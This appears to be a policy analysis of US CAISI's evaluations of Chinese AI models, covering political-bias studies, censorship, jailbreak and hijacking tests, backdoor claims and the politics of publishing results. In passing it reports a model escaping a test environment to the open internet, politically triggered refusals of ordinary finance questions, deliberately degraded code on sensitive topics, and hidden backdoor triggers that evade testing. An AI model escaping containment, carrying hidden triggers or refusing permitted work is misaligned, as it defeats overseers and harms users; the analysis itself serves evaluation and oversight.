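The testing company Vals AI published the most varied of these studies, *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), in October 2026. The study used hundreds of questions, some factual and some about opinions or values, in English, Russian, Spanish, and simplified and traditional Chinese. Each model received a score from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China).

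The chart ranks DeepSeek R1 as the most pro-China model, Kimi K3 as the fourth most, and xAI's Grok 4.7 as the least. Chinese models are mostly towards the pro-China end, but they overlap with models from other countries in the middle. For example, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro leans less towards China than Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked in English whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited extensive documentation.

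Vals AI's study supports CAISI's finding on language. Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, and the difference was much larger for Chinese models. Telling a Chinese model that it was working for a company in the US generally reduced its pro-China lean, as did running it inside software for coding agents. CAISI's published scores cover neither situation, although many American customers use Chinese models in these ways.

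Some results also changed substantially when Vals AI forced models to answer yes or no, and the models reasoned more often about what answer the tester expected. CAISI's free-response questions suit this kind of test better, though a grader has to judge the answers.

Readers of Vals AI's chart can choose whether a refusal counts as neutral, as fully pro-China or not at all. This is a simple solution to the problem with CAISI's score. It matters for DeepSeek because its latest model still refuses many political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refuse and more often endorse the official position.

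Vals AI defines bias more broadly than CAISI does. Vals AI counts an answer as pro-China if it agrees with official positions or describes the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", so a true statement about falling poverty could presumably qualify. CAISI lists only narratives it considers inaccurate or misleading, which is a stricter test if its judgements are sound.

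Those judgements are difficult when the dispute is about status rather than facts. Lin and Sadeghi treat "Taiwan is a part of China" as a false claim. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models up to ten points on Taiwan's sovereignty, and all six Chinese models failed, with R1 scoring zero in both languages. Yet the US has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan. A score that combines statements about sovereignty, which may express a legal position, with falsehoods such as an invented biography of Liu Xiaobo is hard to interpret.

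### Weights, filters and retraining

CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, so the political bias it measured must come from the weights and not from a filter on DeepSeek's service. Downloading the model to avoid Chinese servers therefore wouldn't remove the bias.

People who use the Chinese companies' own services may encounter more censorship than CAISI measured. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's service for Kimi K2.6 refused 20 ordinary finance questions, while an outside provider running the same model answered all 20. Eight were about Kweichow Moutai, a liquor company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Six were about Nintendo and were apparently refused by mistake.

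The evidence on R1 is less consistent. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. R1's answers differed clearly from those of the other models, but those of a version hosted by Amazon didn't. R1's reputation for censorship may therefore come partly from DeepSeek's own service, or Amazon's version may have behaved differently for some other reason. The Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek Says Xi Jinping Is a Dictator* (2025) documents DeepSeek answers that flatly contradict the Chinese government, including on camps and forced labour in Xinjiang.

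Researchers disagree on whether retraining removes the bias. *Guided Intelligence*, a study by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance. According to the think tank CEPA, the study covered models from ten companies, and none was completely free of this guidance. Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Qwen lean less towards China, though the original bias can reappear.

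By contrast, Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the American company CTGT trained a new model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that the censorship could be undone. The two findings are compatible, because CTGT was looking for censorship, while a developer who retrains a Chinese model for customer service has no reason to change its answers about Tibet.

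### Do American models favour America?

Hartford complained, correctly, that NIST hadn't tested American models for American bias. CAISI asked all the models about China and checked their answers against CCP talking points. An American model could repeat false claims that favour the US government and still get a perfect score. The test can therefore show that DeepSeek repeats more CCP narratives than GPT-5 does, but not that it is more biased overall.

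Several researchers have tried to test models for bias toward either the US or China. In *Echoes of Power* (2025), ChatGPT and DeepSeek answered 50 questions on international affairs, and each model's answers reflected the perspective of its home country. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) compares models' rankings of countries with a reference ranking meant to be neutral. In one of its tests, four models almost always ranked the US above its reference position and mostly ranked China below its own.

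*PowerBench* (2026), by contrast, found a bias against the US across 24 models. It tests requests that would shift power from one party to another, and swaps the countries of the user and the target. The bias arose mainly because the models protected American targets least. The study found no net bias for or against China. A model can evidently rank America highly and still do little to protect it in another kind of task.

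Swapping the countries in a test question is a good way to avoid arguments about which narratives are true. *Poli-Bias* (2026) presents pairs of legally equivalent conflicts that differ only in the countries involved. All seven open-weight models tested, from the US, Europe and China, treated equivalent cases unevenly.

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), from Tsinghua University in Beijing and a Brazilian university, used a related technique in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*. They gave the models each statement together with its reverse, so that a model that agreed with everything would score as neutral. The developer's country, the language and the subject affected the results about equally, and every model leaned more towards China when tested in Mandarin.

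Training data may be one cause of pro-China bias. Waight (2026) found Chinese state media in the data used to train language models, and showed that further training on it makes an open-weight model more positive about China's leaders and institutions. Some of this bias can therefore enter an American model unintentionally.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* also includes 100 questions that are sensitive in the US, and no model stood out on them. This is only limited reassurance about American models, because the method measures how far a model departs from a comparison group of mostly Western models and would not detect a bias they all shared.

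The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tested the foreign policy advice that AI models give. *Hawkish AI?* covers more than 400 crisis scenarios based on a database of real disputes between states. DeepSeek-V3 recommended escalation more often than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet. CSIS linked this to a tendency in "other Chinese LLMs like Qwen2", but Google's Gemini and a small version of Meta's Llama fell into the same group in its results. All the models gave more hawkish advice to the US, Britain and France than to Russia and China. That difference is a concern for US advisers whichever country's model they use, and it has little to do with repeating CCP talking points.

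### Is political bias a safety matter?

NIST listed censorship alongside security shortcomings as a possible risk to developers, consumers and national security. Hartford replied that a model trained on Chinese data will naturally reflect Chinese perspectives, and that this isn't a security vulnerability.

He is right in the ordinary technical sense of security. When a hijacked agent reveals a password, an attacker has exploited a weakness, but a model can give a slanted answer about Tiananmen without any attack. The White House had also listed talking points under free speech, not security.

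The case for treating censorship in Chinese models as a public concern is that a government can require companies to restrict answers, which sets it apart from ordinary cultural bias, and that users of a product built on a Chinese model may not know where the model came from. Pan and Xu found that the gap between Chinese and other models shrank on less sensitive topics, which suggests that poor technology or different customers don't fully explain the gap. They caution that their study doesn't prove that regulation caused the censorship.

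American owners can also bias their models. Reuters noted that Grok began endorsing Hitler after Elon Musk announced changes to it. It hardly matters to a reader whether a government or an owner caused a false answer, which is an argument for testing both American and Chinese models. The Trump administration does object to ideological bias in American models, but it polices them through purchasing rules rather than the published tests it uses for Chinese ones. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* notes that the plan calls for federal contractors to use only models free from "top-down ideological bias", which an executive order put into effect the same day.

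The same plan instructs NIST to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risk, according to the text archived by AGORA. NIST is therefore supposed to omit misinformation from its general guidance while its centre measures misleading narratives from the CCP. It is hard to find a safety reason for this difference.

Political restrictions can also cause technical problems. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's models were prone to writing flawed code when a prompt mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, especially persecuted minorities. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank hostile to Beijing, took this as proof that Chinese models act on the party line. The finding doesn't establish intent, since training a model to avoid a subject could accidentally impair its other work. Either way, a company that uses the flawed code has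 a security problem. CAISI could test for this by giving a model the same programming task with and without a sensitive word.

Censorship can also distort safety scores. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models help with information operations (organised efforts to influence opinion). DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless political requests but only 18% of requests involving criticism of China, although similar criticisms appear in mainstream Western reporting. V4 Pro's compliance fell by 55 percentage points. A tester who counted only refusals could mistake this for caution about propaganda. Ten of the 19 models dropped by less than ten percentage points, so safety training doesn't inevitably cause this behaviour.

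The case for testing political content is therefore reasonable, though stronger for a news assistant than for a coding tool. It would be stronger still if CAISI published the questions, reported refusals separately and included American narratives.

CAISI published no results on political narratives or censorship in its May and July 2026 assessments, and Representative Ro Khanna raised the omission in a letter. Outside tests provide some of this information for V4 Pro and Kimi K3, but nobody can tell from CAISI's reports whether Chinese models have become more or less censored since Kimi K2 Thinking.

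## What officials said, which models were reported on, and what was withheld

CAISI's testers don't control how their results reach the public. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summarised two of the assessments, and in June 2026 officials told the centre to pause its public reports. CAISI still continued to publish assessments of Chinese models. It had published five up to July, and on 17 September it released a sixth, on the cyber capabilities of Z.ai's newer model GLM-5.3. CAISI is not known to have published a report of this kind on an American model.

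### "American vs. adversary AI"

In its September 2025 release on DeepSeek, NIST quoted Lutnick calling the report a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI". He said it was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In a post on X, quoted by Tom's Hardware, he also said that letting adversaries control AI poses serious risks to American security.

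CAISI was more cautious in the report itself. MeriTalk quoted CAISI's disclaimers that including a model implied neither an endorsement nor "superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". CAISI also warned that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and described the results as preliminary.

The disclaimers are weak evidence that the testers disagreed with Lutnick, because NIST routinely puts similar notices in publications that name commercial products. Taken literally, the disclaimer about superiority would also contradict NIST's key finding that the best American model beat DeepSeek's on almost every benchmark. The warning about methods matters more, because a word like "dominates" does not convey that caution.

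The results support some of Lutnick's claims better than others. American models led by a wide margin in hacking but barely led in general knowledge. CAISI tested three models from one Chinese company, which can't support a conclusion about "foreign AI", a term that also covers France's Mistral. The testers also ran DeepSeek's weights on their own machines, which no adversary controlled. Any attacker could exploit the main security weakness they found, susceptibility to hijacking.

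The White House used the word "adversary" in the AI Action Plan before Lutnick did, and NIST repeated it in the release when listing CAISI's duties.

In a letter of 1 August 2025 (U.S. Senate, 2025), senators also raised two concerns about DeepSeek with Lutnick: security vulnerabilities in its models and the possible exposure of Americans' data. They cited reports that US officials believed the company was supporting China's military and intelligence services. CAISI's evaluation addressed the first concern but couldn't address the second, because testing downloaded weights doesn't show what DeepSeek does with data from its own service.

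Tom's Hardware pointed out that CAISI hadn't tested DeepSeek's new V3.2. The omission is understandable, since an evaluation with 19 benchmarks takes time. But it meant that Lutnick's verdict, though given in the present tense, was about models DeepSeek was already replacing.

### Plainer reports

NIST's title for the DeepSeek release ended with "Finds Shortcomings and Risks". The next title was simply "CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking", and the GLM-5.2 title was just as plain. The K3 report's title included the word "Preliminary". None of the three later web pages quotes Lutnick or calls China an adversary.

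CAISI's wording also became more careful. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, it called the model "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release and described the model's security and safeguards as "mixed".

CAISI still showed some interest in competition. It took the release of Kimi K2 Thinking as a sign of "growing depth in the PRC's AI sector". The GLM-5.2 assessment includes Z.ai's revenue, its stock market listing and its market value of $65 billion. These details could help readers judge how long the company will keep producing strong models, but not whether GLM-5.2 is safe to install.

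Several published findings are favorable to Chinese models, which doesn't fit the idea that the series is a campaign against Chinese AI. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on most of the benchmarks compared, no public hijacking attack worked on GLM-5.2, and Kimi K2 Thinking repeated very few CCP talking points in Spanish or Arabic.

The finding on resistance to hijacking is better evidence of impartiality than the finding on low price. People who want restrictions on Chinese models can use the low price in their argument, because a cheap rival spreads faster. Resistance to hijacking is much harder to use for that purpose, since it makes the model a safer purchase.

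The developers had little chance to respond. Neither NIST's DeepSeek release nor MeriTalk's article about it includes a comment from the company or the Chinese government. For GLM-5.2, CAISI printed Z.ai's own claims alongside CAISI's results, but only for coding, because Z.ai had published no results for cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards. Asking Z.ai for comment before publication could have filled that gap.

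### Two political readings of Kimi K3

Lutnick commented again after the K3 assessment came out in July 2026. He posted that "CAISI's latest report" showed K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models", and he credited American innovators and technologists with the lead.

The comparison is accurate, but Lutnick left out the British co-authors and the safety findings, including that K3 completed an attack on the simulated company network once. UK AISI and CAISI noted that four publicly released closed-weight models had already completed the same attack, so the ability was "no longer exclusive to a small set of models".

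A few days earlier, David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on AI, had interpreted the same model very differently. He called K3's first place in a front-end coding comparison "concerning," warned that America could lose the AI race, and used this to argue for light regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

Lutnick was reassuring people about America's position and Sacks was warning them, but both treated K3 mainly as news about a race. A low score for K3 supported Lutnick's message and a high score supported Sacks's, so it is hard to predict which results a competitive government would want to publish.

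### No separate reports on American models

When Lutnick announced the new centre in June 2025, he promised that the department would identify vulnerabilities and threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", according to CIO Dive. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

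The centre has tested both American and Chinese models but published its results very unevenly. All six known assessments under the name CAISI are about Chinese models. American models appear in them only for comparison, though the comparisons can be informative. The GLM-5.2 assessment, for example, gives scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on nine benchmarks. That assessment covers GLM-5.2's capabilities, security and safeguards, and CAISI has published no equivalent report on an American model.

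The only close precedents are the joint evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 from 2024, before the centre became CAISI. The centre's study of hijacking attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was mainly about how to test for them.

NIST's May 2026 figure of more than 40 evaluations counts completed tests, whether or not they were published. It isn't clear whether the figure includes the three assessments of Chinese models published by then or the two joint evaluations from 2024. Even if it includes all five, at least 36 evaluations, or nearly nine in ten, had no published report of their own.

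Suppose testers examine ten Chinese and ten American models and find serious weaknesses in four of each. If they publish only the Chinese results, readers learn of four Chinese models with serious weaknesses and no American ones, even though every published report is accurate.

In an article carried by ABC News, the Associated Press compared AI testing with the government's car crash tests, whose results are public. The crash ratings cover American and foreign cars, so buyers can compare them, but CAISI provides no similar list of ratings for AI models.

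### Could a neutral rule have picked the same models?

There are good reasons to test the Chinese models CAISI chose. For its study of open-weight models and hacking, UK AISI selected models that were candidates for the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time of release. That rule doesn't mention nationality, but it led UK AISI to choose two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro.

Japan's AI Safety Institute has since made a similar choice. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the institute published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 30 October and found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code. Britain and Japan are American allies, so their choices aren't fully independent evidence. But any government concerned about what attackers can download would want to test the strongest open-weight models, and in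 2026 the leading candidates were Chinese.

The absence of American reports is harder to justify because UK AISI, which also works with American developers under voluntary agreements, publishes results about their models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes an evaluation in which GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. UK AISI had already published an evaluation of Mythos Preview.

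The White House gave instructions to publish evaluations of Chinese models, while American companies expect confidentiality. Together, these could explain most of the imbalance even if nobody suppressed a result. But the instructions came from a plan for winning the competition with China, so that competition still shaped what the public can read.

Without government reports, the public learns about CAISI's work on American models mostly from the companies. For example, Anthropic reported that CAISI thought highly of Fable's safeguards. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's published documentation for Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or the companies may not have mentioned the ones it found, and a published report would show which.

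### The events of 2026

In April Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House removed him after four days, partly because of its hostility towards Anthropic, according to Transformer. Chris Fall replaced him.

The Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and in May it removed the section of its website about the agreements. Transformer reported that the department gave no explanation.

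On 2 June Trump signed the executive order that gave the security agencies the leading role in reviewing unreleased models. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account, which was based on unnamed sources.

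CAISI could continue testing and sharing results within the government. It soon published again, releasing the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July and the joint K3 assessment on 23 July.

Fall resigned between these two dates. He confirmed his departure on 20 July after about three months in the job, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director. In August, Representative Ro Khanna wrote of reports that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall. The other accounts describe Fall's departure as a resignation, so the evidence that the White House forced him out is much weaker than it is for Burns.

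CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a separate study that Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) did for Anthropic.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told it that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

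On 24 November the centre issued NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and uplift is the extra ability a person gains by using it. The draft covers how to run evaluations, so it doesn't replace reports on particular models.

### What the pause stopped

The dates don't fit a complete halt in June. CAISI published three assessments of Chinese models in the 252 days from the first DeepSeek report to the news of the pause, and three more in the next 100 days. It therefore issued these public reports more than twice as often after the news, although two of the three later ones covered only cyber matters.

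The Associated Press article appeared 52 days after the GLM-5.3 assessment. CAISI had gone longer without publishing before, including 140 days between its reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and V4 Pro. The 52-day gap alone therefore doesn't show that publication had stopped, and the claim depends on the reporter's other evidence. According to the article, questions in Congress about the halt began in August, before CAISI published the GLM-5.3 assessment.

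One explanation is that the pause applied only to American or unreleased models. Another is that officials allowed exceptions for Chinese models, or relaxed the order in July. Gizmodo's account of the order includes no exception by country, and the administration hasn't published the text.

The pause is also puzzling for American models, because CAISI hadn't been publishing separate reports on them before June. If it had any ready or planned, the pause kept the series from becoming more balanced. Otherwise, it mainly confirmed the existing practice of not publishing separate reports on American models.

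CAISI finished the GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it nine days later, the day after K3 came out and alarmed Washington. Nothing in the public record shows that K3 prompted the release. The timing could suggest that officials chose what to release for political effect, but nine days is also an ordinary time for reviewing a government report.

CAISI's V4 Pro report, published on 1 May, contained no results on censorship. It came out more than a month before the order, so the pause can't explain why CAISI stopped publishing those results.

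### The security argument for withholding results

The administration had a security reason for the pause, which according to Gizmodo came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models such as Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the implementation of Trump's AI agenda a "whole-of-government effort". That explains why several agencies were involved, but not why the reports had to stop.

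Secrecy makes sense for some results. If testers find that an unreleased model can break into a widely used product, publishing the details would alert attackers to the flaw before the manufacturer could fix it. A detailed account of a successful jailbreak would help people misuse a model that is already public. Listing the questions a model answered well on a test of biological knowledge could show someone planning harm which model to use.

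Security is a weaker reason to withhold overall scores. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, published during the pause, CAISI reported that Mythos Preview captured 57% of the available flags on ExploitBench, the browser-hacking test. One might expect a security pause to cover that kind of information about a powerful American model. If CAISI could safely publish the figure in a report about a Chinese model, it could presumably do so in a report about Mythos Preview.

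The security argument also applies differently to open-weight models, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and measure its hacking ability. Withholding CAISI's scores would mostly disadvantage defenders who lack the staff to run their own tests. This is a good reason to treat open-weight models differently from unreleased closed ones, but not to treat Chinese models differently from American open-weight models such as gpt-oss.

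According to the Journal, some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Gizmodo reported that the Journal saw the order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The pause may therefore have been partly about which agency would control AI testing, though officials may also have been sincerely worried about leaks.

### Closer to the White House

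According to the Associated Press, critics of the arrangement reported in November fear that the White House could politicise decisions on cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that officials might alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. If officials did so, American companies would benefit and the public would miss warnings about the models it uses most.

Others argue that being closer to President Trump could bring the centre more prominence and possibly more money. The centre's recent history gives this argument some support. Transformer reported that CAISI had only a minor role in the decisions to restrict Fable and Mythos, although Fall had been briefed on the model's capabilities and his office seems to have tested it days before Anthropic took it offline. No law requires American officials or companies to listen to the centre.

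CAISI is also short of money. Transformer put its funding this year at about $15 million, compared with the $10 million allocation in the Associated Press report, because Transformer included half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. By Transformer's count, UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

But the centre can have influence inside the government without officials controlling what it publishes. UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute still publishes critical findings about American models. Britain has less reason than the US to protect American AI companies, so the arrangement might not work as well in Washington.

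Congress has considered making the centre harder to sideline. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House spending rules currently allow. A separate draft would authorise $100 million. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre out of the Commerce Department, because Commerce's main purpose is economic growth. Moving it could reduce that conflict of interest, but two of the possible alternatives, the Departments of War and State, have their own stake in rivalry with China.

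The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It pointed to a new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers, and promised continued American leadership.

### How Congress used the findings

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios on 30 June, asking them to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the NSA and CAISI could work together. In the letter, which his office released, he also praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones. He generalized from weaknesses in DeepSeek's models to warn about "unsafe Chinese platforms". The GLM-5.2 results, published less than three weeks later, made that generalization harder to defend.

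Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the CCP, complained in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August that CAISI no longer published findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He quoted the K3 assessment on the model's failure to refuse offensive cyber work and cited reports that K3 had escaped from a test environment in August and reached the open internet.

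Khanna asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for disinformation and propaganda, but not whether it would test American ones. Pressure to focus on Chinese models therefore came from both parties.

Senator Tom Cotton (2026), the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, urged Lutnick on 29 July to ban government contractors from using Chinese models. The Department of War already barred its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek, and Cotton wanted to extend the ban to more models and the whole government. He also wanted strict export controls on chips and support for American open-weight models.

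Cotton didn't cite CAISI, although it had published two relevant assessments in the previous two weeks. He gave security reasons for the ban but added that it would send "an unmistakable demand signal for American alternatives". A ban on all Chinese models would be a blunt way to use CAISI's evidence, because CAISI found large differences between DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2. Such a ban would be easier to justify for contractors that build military software, where even a small chance of sabotage matters.

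The administration was divided. Straight Arrow News, citing Axios, reported that officials had considered putting several Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, or making American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches. Officials who feared these measures would harm innovation had prevailed until K3 reopened the debate. Sacks objected that restrictions would mainly benefit OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a "duopoly".

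On 20 November, two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation. In their foreword, the chairmen compared Chinese models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, they cited NIST's September finding that a model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.

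They also cited a finding by "an American frontier AI developer" that the model was comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. The developer was Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never got past those of the safeguarded Claude models. Like CAISI, they compared a protected service with weights that anyone can download, which limits the comparison. NIST's finding gives the chairmen's warning some support from outside Anthropic, but it doesn't confirm that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview.

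The chairmen concluded that people could no longer assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about five months before its GLM-5.3 study, so on this evidence the lag was only a little shorter than six months. UK AISI had already estimated a lag of four to seven months in July. The main news was that a Chinese model had now reached a capability Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release.

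The House report's first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". Others concern tracking which models companies use, sharing information about threats and strengthening defences. Evidence about dangerous capabilities directly supports these defensive measures, but it supports building an American alternative only if American open-weight models would be safer, which CAISI's 2026 tests didn't examine.

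### Claims about backdoors

Cotton wrote that backdoors "may be embedded" in open-weight Chinese models and that audits give only limited assurance. Both are reasonable cautions, but neither is a CAISI finding. Although the White House had asked CAISI to assess possible backdoors, the centre's published findings report none, and the GLM-5.2 assessment describes no test for them.

Hijacking tests can't rule out a backdoor. A model could resist every planted instruction in CAISI's simulated office and still have one that activates only when a particular word, date or user's name appears.

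Ordinary testing is also unlikely to find a well-hidden trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 20,000, there are eight trillion possibilities. A tester who tried a million sequences would have about one chance in eight million of finding it. Testers could more easily find a trigger that occurs naturally, such as the name of a government agency, by giving the model the same task with different names.

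The chairmen of the House investigation similarly found that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is a good argument for more specialised tests, but it isn't evidence that any particular model has a backdoor.

The table compares some claims in the letters and the House report with CAISI's published work.

| Claim | Who made it | CAISI's published evidence |
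|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's models have significant security vulnerabilities | Senator Budd | Hijacking and jailbreaking tests support it |
| Kimi K3's safeguards allow offensive cyber work | Representative Khanna | The joint assessment supports it |
| Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment | Representative Khanna, citing outside researchers | No published test |
| Zhipu's newest model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far | House Homeland Security Committee | CAISI's own finding |
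| Chinese models write more vulnerable code for American users | Cotton, citing the consultancy Booz Allen | No published test |
| Chinese models may contain backdoors | Cotton | No published test |
| DeepSeek gives user data to the Chinese authorities | US officials, as cited in the senators' 2025 letter | Tests of downloaded weights can't show this |

CAISI could fairly easily check the claim about code for American users. Testers could give a model the same programming tasks, vary the user's country, and count the security flaws in its answers. Running the same test on American models would show whether the problem is specific to Chinese ones.
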